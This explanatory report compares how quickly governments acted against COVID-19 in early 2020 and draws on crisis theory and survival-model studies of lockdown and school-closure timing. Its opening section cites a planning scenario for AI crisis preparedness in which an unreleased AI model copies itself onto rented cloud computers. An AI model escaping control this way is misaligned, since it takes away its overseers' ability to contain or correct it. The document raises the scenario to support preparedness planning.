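# Why some institutions acted fast in COVID-19, and what AI governance bodies can prepare in advance

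## The theories and the early months of COVID-19

Political scientists, psychologists and organizational researchers have asked for decades why some institutions act quickly to limit the harm from an urgent threat and others act slowly. COVID-19, which spread from Wuhan, China, at the end of 2019, let them compare how nearly every government responded to the same threat within the same few months.

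Those governments had much the same public warnings but moved at very different speeds. On 5 January 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) notified its member states of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. Taiwan had already been screening passengers on flights from Wuhan for five days (Tsou, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *Suppression of the alpha, delta, and omicron variants of SARS-Cov-2 in Taiwan*). Its government also assembled a cross-department taskforce within a week of the first screenings, according to *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan*. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom introduced their first restrictions on gatherings between 10 and 16 March, nine or ten weeks after the WHO notice.

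*Governing the Pandemic* (Boin, McConnell and 't Hart, 2021) asks why most countries took so long to realize what was coming, and why some acknowledged it much earlier than others. Early access to secret information looks like a poor explanation. Taiwan's health authorities were working from Chinese media reports when they wrote to WHO on 31 December to ask for more information, according to *COVID-19* (Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, 2021), the report of a review body that WHO's director-general set up at the request of the member states.

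*The relationship between time to a high COVID-19 response level* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) found that 80 of 148 governments had taken some measure by 12 February, even if only an information campaign, but most escalated to a high level of restriction only after 11 March.

People who design AI governance bodies are interested in the early response to COVID-19 because they face similar questions. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. If that happened today, who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers would that agency need? Few governments have written down an answer. In February 2026, China was the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis, according to The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too*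 (2026).

### The first eleven weeks

The dates below come from WHO (2020), which published a log of its own response, from the Independent Panel and from *Governing the Pandemic*.

- **31 December 2019:** Wuhan's health commission publishes a bulletin on 27 cases of pneumonia of unknown origin. WHO picks it up the same day.
- **5 January 2020:** WHO notifies all member states.
- **13 January:** Thailand confirms the first case outside China.
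- **20 January:** Chinese health experts confirm on national television that the virus passes from person to person.
- **23 January:** Wuhan goes into lockdown. China has reported 830 cases and 25 deaths.
- **24 January:** France reports the first cases in Europe.
- **30 January:** WHO declares a public health emergency of international concern, the loudest alarm it can sound. There are 98 cases in 18 countries outside China.
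- **21 February:** Cases rise rapidly in northern Italy.
- **10 to 16 March:** Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, in that order, introduce their first restrictions.
- **11 March:** WHO describes the outbreak as a pandemic, with 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries.

News of the cluster got out within a day or so, but official confirmation that people were infecting each other took almost three weeks more. WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, a week after its expert committee had split evenly on whether to recommend doing so. Most governments still took no forceful action in February, which the Panel calls "a lost month", although by the start of that month they all had WHO's warning and could see a city of millions under lockdown.

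### What counts as a crisis

Researchers use the word "crisis" more narrowly than journalists do. *The Crisis Approach* (Boin, 't Hart and Kuipers, 2017) uses a definition from a 1989 book, in which a crisis is a serious threat to a community's basic values or systems that demands urgent decisions under deep uncertainty.

The threat has to touch something people regard as fundamental, such as their safety, their health or the rule of law. Its source doesn't matter much, so the same theory covers floods, bank failures and viruses. Urgency separates a crisis from a problem that is merely large. A looming pension deficit may do great damage, but few politicians worry about it, because they can leave it for later. Uncertainty means that leaders don't know how bad things will get, what would work or how people would react. Mark Rutte, then the Dutch prime minister, said he had to make all of the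 decisions with half of the knowledge.

On this view, a situation is a crisis because people perceive it as one. This definition makes sense in sociology, but it makes speed hard to measure. If timing starts only when leaders feel threatened, a government that ignored the virus until its hospitals filled up and then locked down in three days counts as fast. Measuring the response interval, the time between two marked points in a response, therefore requires a starting point that doesn't depend on anyone's perception, such as the WHO notice of 5 January. The problem is worst in a creeping crisis, where a threat builds slowly and visibly without prompting a proportionate response.

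### What leaders have to do

The best-known list of crisis tasks comes from Boin, 't Hart, Stern and Sundelius (2016), in *Managing Crises*, who treat crises as stress tests of political systems. They give leaders five tasks:

- **Sense-making:** working out what is going on.
- **Decision-making and coordinating:** making the hard choices and getting many organizations to carry them out together.
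- **Meaning-making:** giving the public an account of events that people accept.
- **Accounting:** explaining afterwards what the government did, and so bringing the crisis to a political end.
- **Learning:** changing plans, organizations and laws in the light of what happened.

*The Crisis Approach* has a longer version that separates coordination from decision-making and makes early detection a separate first task. Treating detection separately is useful for COVID-19 because detection in the narrow sense worked. Doctors in Wuhan noticed the odd pneumonias and sent samples for sequencing, and surveillance systems abroad picked up the local alert almost at once. The trouble came afterwards, in deciding what the alert meant and what to do about it.

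Only some of these tasks can directly delay a first response. A government may misread the threat, fail to decide, or decide and then find that its agencies can't act together. Meaning-making can cause delay less directly, since a leader may put off a measure if they doubt the public will accept it. Accounting and learning come too late to help in the current crisis, but they affect how prepared a government is for the next one. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, caused by a related coronavirus, several Asian governments set up clear chains of command for future outbreaks, and these were in place in January 2020.

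### Six explanations of speed

**Sense-making** is social as well as individual, so a specialist can understand a warning without the people who could act on it coming to share that understanding. Boin and colleagues argue in *Governing the Pandemic* that if too few powerful people sense a threat, the system will respond too late or not at all. They also distinguish noticing a signal from correctly judging how far the problem could escalate.

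But an institution can recognize that a threat may be serious and still wait because the evidence falls short of its **evidentiary standard**, the amount and kind of proof it normally requires. Precautionary action means acting against a serious possible harm before the evidence is conclusive. The Panel attributes part of the inaction in February to uncertainty about how dangerous the virus was, which made "wait and see" look less burdensome than a concerted response.

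The Dutch case shows why these two explanations should be kept separate. In January, Dutch health officials put the new virus on their list of the most serious notifiable diseases, next to smallpox and Ebola. The first restrictions came on 12 March. The officials had clearly noticed the threat, so the delay must have arisen at a later stage.

One candidate is **decision authority**, meaning who may decide. Many people favour centralization, which moves decisions to fewer people or to a higher level of government, because fewer people have to agree. Crisis researchers are more sceptical. Boin and colleagues argue in *The Crisis Approach* that delegating decisions to lower levels usually makes a response more resilient, and psychologists have long warned of threat rigidity, the tendency under threat to use less information, concentrate control and fall back on familiar routines. At first glance,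 the COVID-19 evidence is mixed. The Panel found that most of the countries that contained the virus aggressively ran their response through a centralized structure, while *The Effect of Health and Economic Costs on Governments' Policy Responses*, a statistical study of why some countries took longer to lock down, found that decentralized federal states locked down more quickly than unitary ones.

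Decision-makers also need the legal authority to act. **Pre-delegated powers** are powers that a legislature grants before a crisis, for an official to use once a stated condition, the trigger, is met. Taiwan used its communicable disease law on 15 January, a week before its first confirmed case, to put COVID-19 in a category that strengthened surveillance and containment. Boin singles out Finland among European countries in an interview for Leiden University's *Why the western world was too late to respond to Covid*. Finnish planners still treated war as a real possibility after the Cold War, and their plans provided for the government to take charge quickly.

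**Slack** is people, money, equipment or knowledge beyond what normal work needs. Many western countries had no stock of face masks because, according to Boin, it was considered inefficient to hold things that weren't needed straight away. *Learning from the COVID-19 crisis* (Boin, Lodge and Luesink, 2020) lists shortages of test capacity and contact tracers, the staff who find and warn people an infected person has met, among the reasons policymakers couldn't tell how far the virus had spread. Slack might also slow a government down if spare hospital capacity makes waiting look safe. There is a hint of this in the study of lockdown timing, where health care capacity and expected economic cost together made up about 65 percent of the importance the model assigned to the drivers of delay. The study suggests that both may have biased how governments judged the risk.

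Finally, plans may not fit the crisis. **Improvisation** means designing an action while carrying it out, which is hard for public agencies because they exist to do routine work lawfully and efficiently. Dutch policymakers had described their pandemic planning as excellent, and expert advice before 2020 held that forced quarantine was impractical. Governments ended up improvising much of their response or copying it from each other. Taiwan's laboratory staff did something similar in the first days of January, when they began adapting existing pneumonia diagnostics into test kits for a disease nobody had yet identified.

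Each explanation implies something about who should have moved first, and each could turn out wrong.

| Factor | Prediction about speed | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sense-making | Governments whose leaders grasped the threat early acted early | Leaders who understood in January and still waited until March |
| Evidentiary standard | Given the same information, governments that accepted weaker proof acted sooner | Precautionary and proof-demanding governments moving at the same time |
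| Decision authority | Governments with a clear decision-maker acted sooner; on the centralization view, a decision-maker at the top was fastest | Systems with divided or unclear authority moving as fast as the rest |
| Pre-delegated powers | Governments with emergency powers already in law acted sooner than those that had to pass new ones | Governments that left ready powers unused for weeks |
| Slack | Governments with spare tests, staff and stocks acted sooner | Well-supplied governments that waited because they felt safe |
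| Improvisation | Where the plan didn't fit, governments that left it early acted sooner | Fast governments that mostly followed an existing plan |

### Fast, right and comparable

A fast response can be wrong. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators misread a minor fault and made matters worse by applying the correct procedure for a different problem. They couldn't see why the trouble persisted, so they applied it again, until someone worked out the real cause just in time. Acting faster would not have helped them. Boin and colleagues retell the case in *The Crisis Approach* to show how a complex system can mislead even trained staff.

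Speed turned out to matter a great deal with COVID-19, because infections can multiply exponentially. The Panel found that countries which recognized the threat early and reacted comprehensively fared much better than those that waited. But in January 2020 nobody could be sure that speed would matter so much. Many experts expected the outbreak to die out or to be fairly mild, like the H1N1 swine flu of 2009. An institution that would have acted in the first week of January might also act on many clusters of cases that never spread widely, and we can't tell from a single real pandemic how many such false alarms there would be.

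COVID-19 is also an observational test. Countries did not get their emergency laws or mask stockpiles at random, and many other differences between them (confounders) could produce the same pattern. The virus reached some countries later, so they could watch others first. Population density and willingness to follow rules also differed, which matters especially when researchers use deaths to judge a response. Boin, Lodge and Luesink decline to rank countries in their early study, partly because administrations and health systems started from such different positions. Governments also copied each other, so 148 responses provide considerably fewer than 148 independent observations.

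The Panel studied 28 countries, which it chose partly by death rate to include the best, the worst and those in between. This method is reasonable for finding what successful countries had in common, but weak for showing that those features caused their success, because reviewers who know the outcome can easily find merit in whatever the successful countries did.

Experience with earlier epidemics is a plausible but unreliable explanation for how well countries limited early COVID-19 deaths, though it features in nearly every account of why East Asia did well. *Why were some countries more successful than others in curbing early COVID-19 mortality impact?*, which compares combinations of conditions instead of single causes, identifies some countries that did poorly despite such experience and others that did well without it.

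Taiwan had the memory of SARS, a disease law ready to use, an agency that took the lead, and laboratories that could adapt quickly. Its speed therefore fits almost every row of the table, which makes it less informative than its fame suggests. Countries that had only some of these things are more informative. Finland, for example, had planned for its government to take charge quickly because of the Cold War rather than SARS.

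## Measuring how fast governments acted

Comparing many countries requires a measure of speed. Several reasonable measures exist, and they put the same governments in different orders.

### Where the clock starts and stops

A government's response has three intervals: from warning to recognition, from recognition to decision, and from decision to effect. Germany illustrates the first two. At the end of January its health minister, Jens Spahn, was still comparing the coronavirus to flu. In mid-February he told parliament that he couldn't rule out a global pandemic. About two weeks later he declared that the epidemic had arrived and ordered the regional governments to activate their pandemic plans. The first restrictions on large events followed on 10 March. By the dates that Boin, McConnell and 't Hart give, Germany took about four weeks to go from WHO's alarm to open recognition, and then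 less than two weeks to reach a decision.

The third interval is easy to overlook. The British government announced on 18 March that it would close schools, but the closure took effect on 23 March. Measures also differ in how much they change what people do. *Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission* (Summan and Nandi, 2021) used Google's phone location data to compare countries that introduced a measure with similar countries that hadn't. Strict lockdowns that began within 30 days of the first case cut visits to grocery shops and pharmacies by about 31 percent within two days, and looser lockdowns cut them by about 20 percent. School closures had no clear effect on movement, though they may still have reduced infections among children. A government that closed schools early and did nothing else could therefore have decided quickly but waited a long time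 for results.

Nobody has consistently dated when each government recognized the threat across 150 countries, so cross-national studies mostly use the time from some starting event to the first measure of a given kind. Boin, McConnell and 't Hart list the relevant dates for four European countries, and the table below converts them into days until the first restriction.

| Clock starts at | UK | Germany | Sweden | Netherlands | Order, fastest first |
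|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First infection in the country | 47 | 43 | 40 | 14 | Netherlands, Sweden, Germany, UK |
| WHO alarm, 30 January | 46 | 40 | 41 | 42 | Germany, Sweden, Netherlands, UK |
| First death in the country | 11 | 1 | 0 | 6 | Sweden, Germany, Netherlands, UK |

The Netherlands is the fastest of the four by almost four weeks in the first row and third in the other two. It leads the first row because its first known case came late, on 27 February, a month after Germany's, and not because its government did anything special. The UK is last from every starting point, so that part of the ranking is fairly solid. Counting from WHO's notice of 5 January instead of its alarm adds 25 days to every country's total and doesn't change the order, and the same is true of any other fixed date. The order changes only when the count starts from a local event, such as a country's first known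 case.

The best starting date depends on the question. A common date shows how long each government took to act on a warning that all of them had. If that date is the WHO alarm, though, the measure leaves out any delay by WHO itself. The first case is a better start for studying reactions to a local threat, but its date depends on air traffic and on how hard the country was looking. The first death is harder to miss, but by then the most useful weeks have passed. The choice of date also matters outside Europe. EUISS, the European Union's research institute for security policy, points out that South Korea and Singapore were faster than China if the count runs from the first confirmed case to emergency measures.

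The choice of end point matters just as much. Sweden's first measure, on 11 March, was a ban on gatherings of more than 500 people. The UK's came five days later but set the limit at 50. Singapore was one of the fastest countries in the world to respond. It began looking for and isolating suspected cases among travellers from Wuhan on 2 January, three weeks before its first confirmed case. But it was one of the slowest to close its schools, which it did on 7 April, 75 days after that case.

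### Why a few days matter

A delay of a few days matters much more in an epidemic that nobody has yet slowed down than it would for most policies. If cases double every d days, waiting t days multiplies them by 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of three days, a week's delay multiplies cases by 2^(7/3), or about five. The same delay multiplies them by about 2.6 if they double every five days, and by about 11 if they double every two.

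Germany's first restrictions came six days before the UK's. If infections had been doubling every three days in both countries and the measures had worked equally well, that gap would correspond to a fourfold difference in infections. Neither assumption is quite true.

*Evaluating the COVID-19 responses of Belgium, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden*, a modelling study that also covers the UK, gives a rough check on the arithmetic. The study used deaths to estimate how many people each infected person went on to infect throughout the first wave. It then shifted those estimates by one or three days to simulate the whole country reacting later. A one-day delay multiplied first-wave deaths by 1.2 in Belgium and Denmark and 1.3 in Germany. A three-day delay multiplied them by 2.2 in Belgium, 2.0 in Denmark and 2.4 in Germany. These results are close to the 1.26 and 2 that a three-day doubling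 time predicts. The estimates are uncertain. Belgium's range is 0.9 to 1.6 for a one-day delay, which includes the possibility of no effect, and 1.7 to 3.0 for a three-day delay.

A day's delay also mattered more in some countries than in others, because cases grew at different speeds. Known cases went from 10 to 1,000 in 8 days in Italy and in 48 days in Bulgaria, which means they doubled every 1.2 days and every 7.2 days respectively. The Italian figure is probably too fast to reflect spread alone, since testing was also catching up with existing infections. Even so, two governments that acted 20 days after their first case could have faced epidemics of very different sizes. Some researchers therefore count cases at the time of the decision instead of days since the first case.

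### How event-history models work

There are two problems with using average waits to test whether governments with a certain feature acted sooner. First, some governments hadn't acted when the data ended, so we know only that they waited at least that long. Sweden, for example, kept most of its schools open, so it has no waiting time for school closures to average. Second, conditions changed while governments waited, as case counts rose and other countries acted.

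Event-history models, which medical researchers call survival models, handle both problems. For each day, the model estimates the chance that a government that hasn't yet acted will act that day, which is called the hazard. A government that never acts still provides data for every day it goes without acting, and the model can update each government's case count daily.

Most of this literature uses the Cox model, which writes the hazard as

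h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a background chance of acting on day t, the x's are features of the country, and the b's are the effects to estimate. On each day when some government acts, the model compares it with all the governments that are still waiting. They share the same background chance, so h₀(t) cancels out, and the researcher doesn't have to specify how the general pressure to act built up during March 2020.

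Researchers usually report hazard ratios, which are exp(b). A ratio above 1 means acting sooner, and a ratio below 1 means acting later. If a government has a constant 10 percent chance of acting each day, it takes 10 days to act on average. A ratio of 1.32 raises the daily chance to about 13 percent and shortens the average wait to about 7.6 days, while a ratio of 0.70 lowers the chance to 7 percent and lengthens the wait to about 14 days.

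A hazard ratio compares rates, not numbers of days. Its size depends on the units of the feature, so a ratio of 0.97 per point on a 100-point scale can be a larger effect than 0.70 per hospital bed. The model also doesn't show whether the feature caused the difference in speed.

### More capable governments closed down later

In most of the data, well-run states were slower to act than others, at least on disruptive measures, even though they can spot a threat, draft rules and enforce them quickly.

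*Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences* (Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit, 2021) studied school closures and national lockdowns in up to 31 European countries before April 2020. Its main outcome was the number of confirmed cases a country had when it adopted the measure, on a logarithmic scale. It measured government capacity with the World Bank's government effectiveness index, which rates things like the quality of public services and the competence and independence of the civil service.

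Countries that scored one standard deviation higher on effectiveness, a typical gap in the sample, had on average nearly three times as many cases when they closed schools. If cases doubled every three days, that is a delay of a little under five days. Countries with higher scores for pandemic preparedness also acted later, and having a recently updated pandemic plan didn't help. Countries with a separate health ministry or a health minister with medical training tended to close schools earlier.

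With so few countries, Toshkov and colleagues could test only a few factors at a time, and most of their models control only for population. For government effectiveness, they also controlled for the date of the first case, income per person and hospital beds, and got a coefficient of 0.74 with a standard error of 0.31. In that model, countries one standard deviation higher in effectiveness had about twice as many cases when they closed schools, a smaller difference than without the added controls but still substantial. Their Cox models, which count days from the first case, gave mostly similar results.

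A global study of school closures in up to 170 countries reached a similar result with a better design. It started every country's clock on 28 January and ran to 7 April. Its Cox model compared only countries that confirmed their first case on the same day, which addresses the problem with the Dutch clock. Each extra point of government effectiveness, on a scale from 0 to 10, lowered the hazard of closing schools by 32 percent. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of effectiveness, roughly from Egypt to Italy, delayed closure by about eight days.

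Summan and Nandi compared how quickly about 120 countries introduced lockdowns, school closures and travel bans, grouping the countries by their score on an index of pandemic preparedness. Countries above the median score took 22 days on average from first case to measure, against 10 for those below it. Measured from the tenth case, the averages fall to about 13 and 3 days, and the gap shrinks from 12 days to 9.

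Countries with stronger health systems also tended to act later. In *Containing the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Siedschlag and Yan (2020) used data on 124 countries to study when governments imposed their first domestic restriction of any kind. Each extra point of health system capacity, on a 100-point scale, was associated with a hazard about 3 percent lower (a coefficient of about -0.03), where the hazard is the daily chance of a first restriction in a country that had none yet. A 20-point difference, about one standard deviation, corresponded to a hazard about 45 percent lower. WHO's description of the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March had a far larger effect, raising the daily probability of starting restrictions by about 16 percentage points.

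The model can't handle governments that acted before their first case, so it covers only 87 to 90 countries and leaves out many of the governments we would most like to understand. Health system capacity made no difference to how soon countries reached their strictest level of restrictions.

The main exception is *What determines governments' response time to COVID-19* (De Simone and Mourao, 2021), which covers restrictions on internal travel in 149 countries and includes 109 of them in its regressions. Instead of a Cox model, it uses a two-stage regression on the number of days, to try to correct for the way death rates and policy influence each other. Government effectiveness had no statistically significant effect. But when days are counted from the first case, the estimate is 0.19 days per percentile point, which implies a difference of about nine days between the 25th and 75th percentiles.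 That is almost the same as in the global school-closure study, though with a much wider margin of error. The estimate is too imprecise to confirm or contradict the other results.

Wealth mattered more in their results. Counting from the first case, a country twice as rich as another waited roughly six days longer to impose restrictions. (The article's text puts the effect at eight days for each extra 1 percent of income, but its own table implies about two hours.) Other findings depended on the starting point. Strong rule of law was associated with delay only when they counted from the first case. Having a woman as head of government was associated with restrictions about eight days sooner, but only when they counted from the first death.

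These studies overlap too much to count as independent confirmations. Most take their policy dates from the same Oxford database, several use the same World Bank ratings, and all cover the same few weeks. Still, the link between capacity and later closures holds up well enough across different samples, measures of timing and controls to need an explanation.

### Why capable governments might have waited

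Differences in testing probably exaggerate the pattern rather than create it. A capable state finds its first case sooner, so its response time is counted from an earlier date. It also finds more cases after that, which makes its decision look later on Toshkov and colleagues' measure. But when Siedschlag and Yan added a score for how well each country detects outbreaks, their result held. When the global study assumed that the least democratic and least effective countries reported only half their cases, a week late, its results barely changed.

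Toshkov and colleagues favour false confidence: governments that thought they could cope with an outbreak later saw less reason to act early. No study measured confidence directly, but there is a suggestive sequel. Several Eastern European governments with lower capacity acted fast in the spring, did well, and then delayed new restrictions in the autumn. Their capacity can't have changed much in six months, but their confidence may have. (Overconfidence in pandemic plans comes up again under threat recognition.)

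Another possibility is that capable governments chose a proportionate strategy. A state with good laboratories and contact tracers can try to isolate infected people and keep closures in reserve, while a state without them must rely mainly on closures. If this explanation is right, capable governments should have been late with closures but early with testing and tracing, a combination we wouldn't expect from false confidence alone. The global study found that more effective governments were indeed slower to close workplaces and restrict movement, but quicker to introduce health measures such as comprehensive testing and contact tracing.

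Singapore's education minister gave this reasoning openly, saying that the country still had options and wasn't among those forced into sudden closures. El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, closed schools on 11 March, before the country had a confirmed case. He argued that if Italy and South Korea weren't prepared, El Salvador was much less so.

This also explains why the average delay in Summan and Nandi's data was longest in East Asia and the Pacific, at about 40 days, compared with about 7 days in sub-Saharan Africa. East Asia and the Pacific includes Singapore, South Korea and New Zealand, which Boin, McConnell and 't Hart count among the few governments that grasped the threat and acted immediately. A long wait before closing schools or locking down can mean that a government was slow, or that it had contained the virus by other means.

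The two explanations are hard to separate in a case like the UK, which was among the first countries in Europe to test and trace and among the last to impose disruptive restrictions. The government seems to have followed a proportionate strategy but placed too much confidence in the lighter measures. Timing data can't show whether such a strategy was sound, because that depends on whether testing and tracing could keep up with the virus.

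Weak hospitals may have forced some governments to act early, since they couldn't handle a surge of patients. Siedschlag and Yan's result fits this explanation. So does a study of 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, by Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020), *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*. In that study, each extra hospital bed per 1,000 people was associated with slower adoption of measures (hazard ratio 0.70). In Toshkov and colleagues' European data, however, countries with more beds acted sooner. Government effectiveness also still had an effect after both Toshkov's study and the global study controlled for beds, so hospital capacity can't fully explain how fast governments acted.

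Governments also copied each other. Sebhatu and colleagues measured the time from each country's first case to its adoption of five policies. They found that about 80 percent of OECD countries adopted the same four within two weeks in March 2020, despite very different epidemics. Each earlier adopter in a country's region was associated with a 32 percent higher rate of adoption (hazard ratio 1.32, 95 percent confidence interval 1.13 to 1.54). The country's own death rate was a poor predictor of when it would adopt a policy.

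Neighbors also share travellers and outbreaks, so some of this apparent copying may be a reaction to the same danger. Effective governments closed later both in the global study, which compared countries with the same first-case date, and in the study by Toshkov and colleagues, which controlled for that date. This is evidence against the idea that less capable states closed sooner only because the virus reached them later, when they had more examples to copy.

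The proportionate strategy has the most direct support of these explanations, because it correctly predicted something about testing and tracing. For the argument about slack, this means spare capacity also gives a government alternatives to drastic action.

### Were democracies slower?

The studies disagree on this more sharply than on capacity.

| Study | Countries analysed | What it timed | More capable states | More democratic states |
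|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshkov and colleagues | Up to 31, Europe | Cases at school closure and lockdown | Later | Freer countries later, but no clear effect after controlling for trust |
| Global school-closure study | Up to 170 | School closure, from 28 January | Later | Sooner |
| Sebhatu and colleagues | 36, OECD | Five policies, from first case | Later with more hospital beds | Later |
| Siedschlag and Yan | 87 to 90 | First domestic restriction, from first case | Later with stronger health systems | Not tested |
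| De Simone and Mourao | 109 | Internal travel limits, from first case or first death | No clear effect | Later in some models, from first death only |
| Summan and Nandi | About 120 | Three measures, from first case | Later with higher preparedness | No clear effect on delay |

The most useful disagreement is between the OECD study and the global one, because both use the same index of electoral democracy. In the OECD study, Sebhatu and colleagues report a hazard ratio of 0.939 per point on a scale from 0 to 100, so a ten-point increase almost halves the hazard (a ratio of about 0.53). In the global study, the same increase raises the hazard by about 35 percent.

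Democracy could plausibly slow a government's response or speed it up. Democratic governments have to deliberate, answer to courts and opposition parties, and worry about restricting freedoms, but they also face voters who may punish them for deaths. The global study found that electoral competition was associated with earlier closures and that levels of participation weren't, which fits the argument about voters. The effect was largest where the civil service was weak, with closures 12 to 16 days earlier at low government effectiveness, compared with 5 to 7 days earlier at high effectiveness.

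The disagreement probably comes from the difference in samples. OECD countries average 83 on the democracy index with a standard deviation of only 9, so Sebhatu and colleagues' study mostly compares strong democracies with slightly weaker ones, while the global study compares democracies with autocracies. The choice of policy doesn't explain the disagreement, since Sebhatu and colleagues' result comes mainly from school and workplace closures.

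The studies also differ in that only the global study controls for government effectiveness. Strong democracies tend to have effective governments, and effective governments closed later, so omitting effectiveness could make democracy itself look slow. How the studies measure timing may add to the difference between their results, because the OECD study counts from each country's first case and doesn't restrict its comparisons to countries that the virus reached on the same day.

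De Simone and Mourao's results show how fragile these estimates can be. In one of their models, a higher democracy score goes with a slower response after the first death, but a higher score for "voice and accountability", which measures something very similar, goes with a faster one.

The global study is better for comparing democracies with autocracies because it includes many of both. It does not support the idea that democracies were generally slower to close schools. They had a lead on school closures, but not on stay-at-home orders. The OECD finding is at most evidence about degrees of democracy among rich countries, and it only just reaches conventional statistical significance (p = 0.048).

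## Recognizing the threat

Timing studies show when governments acted, but risk ratings, minutes and interviews give a better idea of what officials believed while they waited. In the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK, experts were following the virus by January, but for about six more weeks they misjudged what it would do in their own countries.

### From signal to shared judgment

Sense-making has four steps: a signal arrives, someone judges what it means, the judgment reaches people with power, and they accept it. Each step can fail on its own.

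Warnings compete for the attention of policymakers, who hear about possible threats almost daily. Many warnings are ambiguous or turn out to be wrong. When COVID-19 emerged, UK Prime Minister Boris Johnson was preoccupied with Brexit, and the Dutch were watching two winter storms.

Judging the signal is hard because exponential growth looks harmless at first and people struggle to recognize something they have never experienced. Before Hurricane Katrina in 2005, officials knew in theory that a storm could break the levees around New Orleans, but Boin and colleagues argue in *Governing the Pandemic* that these officials had never imagined it happening. Similarly, Jacco Wallinga, who led infectious disease modelling at the Dutch public health institute, recalled that the speed of the outbreak in the first data from China looked like a measurement error.

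A sound judgment may then fail to get through to the people who need to act on it. Large organizations keep information in separate units, and experts often phrase warnings in technical or probabilistic terms, partly because a false alarm could damage their reputation. Sweden's Public Health Agency recommended in January that regional laboratories start testing for the virus themselves. *Coronapandemin*, a Swedish case study by Ekengren, Engström and Rhinard (2021), reports that just under half could do so by mid-March. The regional doctors understood the information, but they couldn't picture quickly enough what it would mean locally.

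Finally, leaders may understand a warning and still not want to act on it. They may see no solution, fear a panic, or hope to minimize the issue until after an election. The leaders of the US, Russia, Mexico and Brazil knew about the virus and its possible consequences, and worked hard to play down the threat. Better surveillance wouldn't have helped much in those countries. In the Netherlands and Sweden, the main failure came earlier, when experts assessed the warning signs.

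### How far COVID-19 was a creeping crisis

The term "creeping crisis" is meant for threats that people can see coming. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, define it as a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that meets four conditions:

- it develops over time and space;
- earlier events foreshadow it;
- it gets varying amounts of political or public attention;
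- the authorities deal with it only partly or inadequately.

A creeping crisis differs from a fast-burning one such as the 9/11 attacks, which is obvious to everyone at once. In a creeping crisis, attention can rise or fall independently of the danger. Dealing with a symptom may even make things worse if people then stop paying attention while the underlying threat keeps growing.

COVID-19 fits most of this well. Two other coronavirus diseases, SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2012, had foreshadowed it. Sweden's 2017 national security strategy listed health threats, including pandemics, among the eight greatest dangers to the country. Yet the share of Swedes worried about the new virus fell during the first half of February 2020.

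COVID-19 fits the concept of a creeping crisis less well on speed. It went from a local cluster to a European emergency in about ten weeks, while climate change and antibiotic resistance build up over decades. In *Governing the Pandemic*, Boin and colleagues concede that COVID-19 was not quite as slow as a creeping crisis, but say that governments still had plenty of time to learn about the threat.

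Calling COVID-19 a creeping crisis also can't explain why the response was inadequate, because an inadequate response is part of the definition. The label makes it easy to judge past decisions with hindsight, too. Ekengren and colleagues conclude that Sweden should have treated the outbreak as an acute national crisis in December 2019, when Wuhan had only just announced the first cluster. Treating outbreaks as national crises that early would produce many false alarms.

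Their account of how officials thought is more useful. They argue that national officials see domestic threats as present and foreign ones as belonging to an indefinite future, even when the foreign threat is approaching. On 25 February, as the Italian outbreak grew rapidly, the Swedish government gave WHO 40 million kronor to help countries with weak health care. That same day, an adviser to the Italian government left a European meeting with the impression that most of the others saw Italy, rather than the virus, as the problem.

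### What the experts had in front of them

The table sets some of the main assessments next to the evidence available at the time.

| Date (2019–20) | Evidence available | Assessment or action |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Screenshots of Wuhan laboratory reports on an internet forum | Taiwanese officials start boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers for fever |
| 16 January | A case in Thailand; no official confirmation of spread between people | Sweden's state epidemiologist, Anders Tegnell, says the virus doesn't seem good at spreading between people |
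| 24 January | Confirmed spread between people; Wuhan in lockdown; first cases in France | A spokesperson for the Dutch public health institute calls the risk of infections in the Netherlands "very low" |
| 27 January | The same, with more cases abroad | Dutch experts have the virus put on the list of most dangerous diseases; Taiwan starts checking patients' travel histories |
| 31 January | WHO's international alarm; first infections in the UK | UK advisers rate the risk "moderate" |
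| 21 February | Three known cases in Italy, all people from China; clusters in France and Germany | Aura Timen, a Dutch government adviser, doubts that the virus will spread quickly through Europe |
| 10 March | First signs of spread within Sweden | Sweden's agency rates the risk of domestic spread "very high" |
| 12 March | The EU's disease agency says the virus can no longer be contained | The UK raises its rating to "high"; the Netherlands introduces its first restrictions |

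The European experts weren't unusual. On 13 February the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's disease agency, still described the risk to people in the EU and the UK as low. Timen's view on 21 February was also reasonable given the cases she knew about. But within days Italy had 150 known cases, which suggests the virus had been spreading there unnoticed for some time.

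On 27 January, the Netherlands listed COVID-19 as a disease that doctors had to report whenever they suspected a case. The listing also gave the health minister extra powers, which went unused. It was the next step in a protocol, and officials could take it without believing that an epidemic was coming, even though it looks in retrospect like early recognition. The government's expert advisers, the Outbreak Management Team, saw no reason to limit carnival or professional football, even with cases in Germany a few miles from the border.

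The Dutch experts changed their minds when hospitals in the province of Noord-Brabant began to call in early March. Tests there found that 4 percent of medical staff had the virus. On 10 March the team's chairman, Jaap van Dissel, warned parliament that the health system could soon be overwhelmed. Three days later he told a newspaper that it was safe to visit bars and restaurants, and two days after that the government closed them. *Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2021) includes interviews in which several of the experts admit they underestimated the virus. Diederik Gommers, a professor of intensive care, said of the pictures from China and Italy, "You see it, but you do not feel it."

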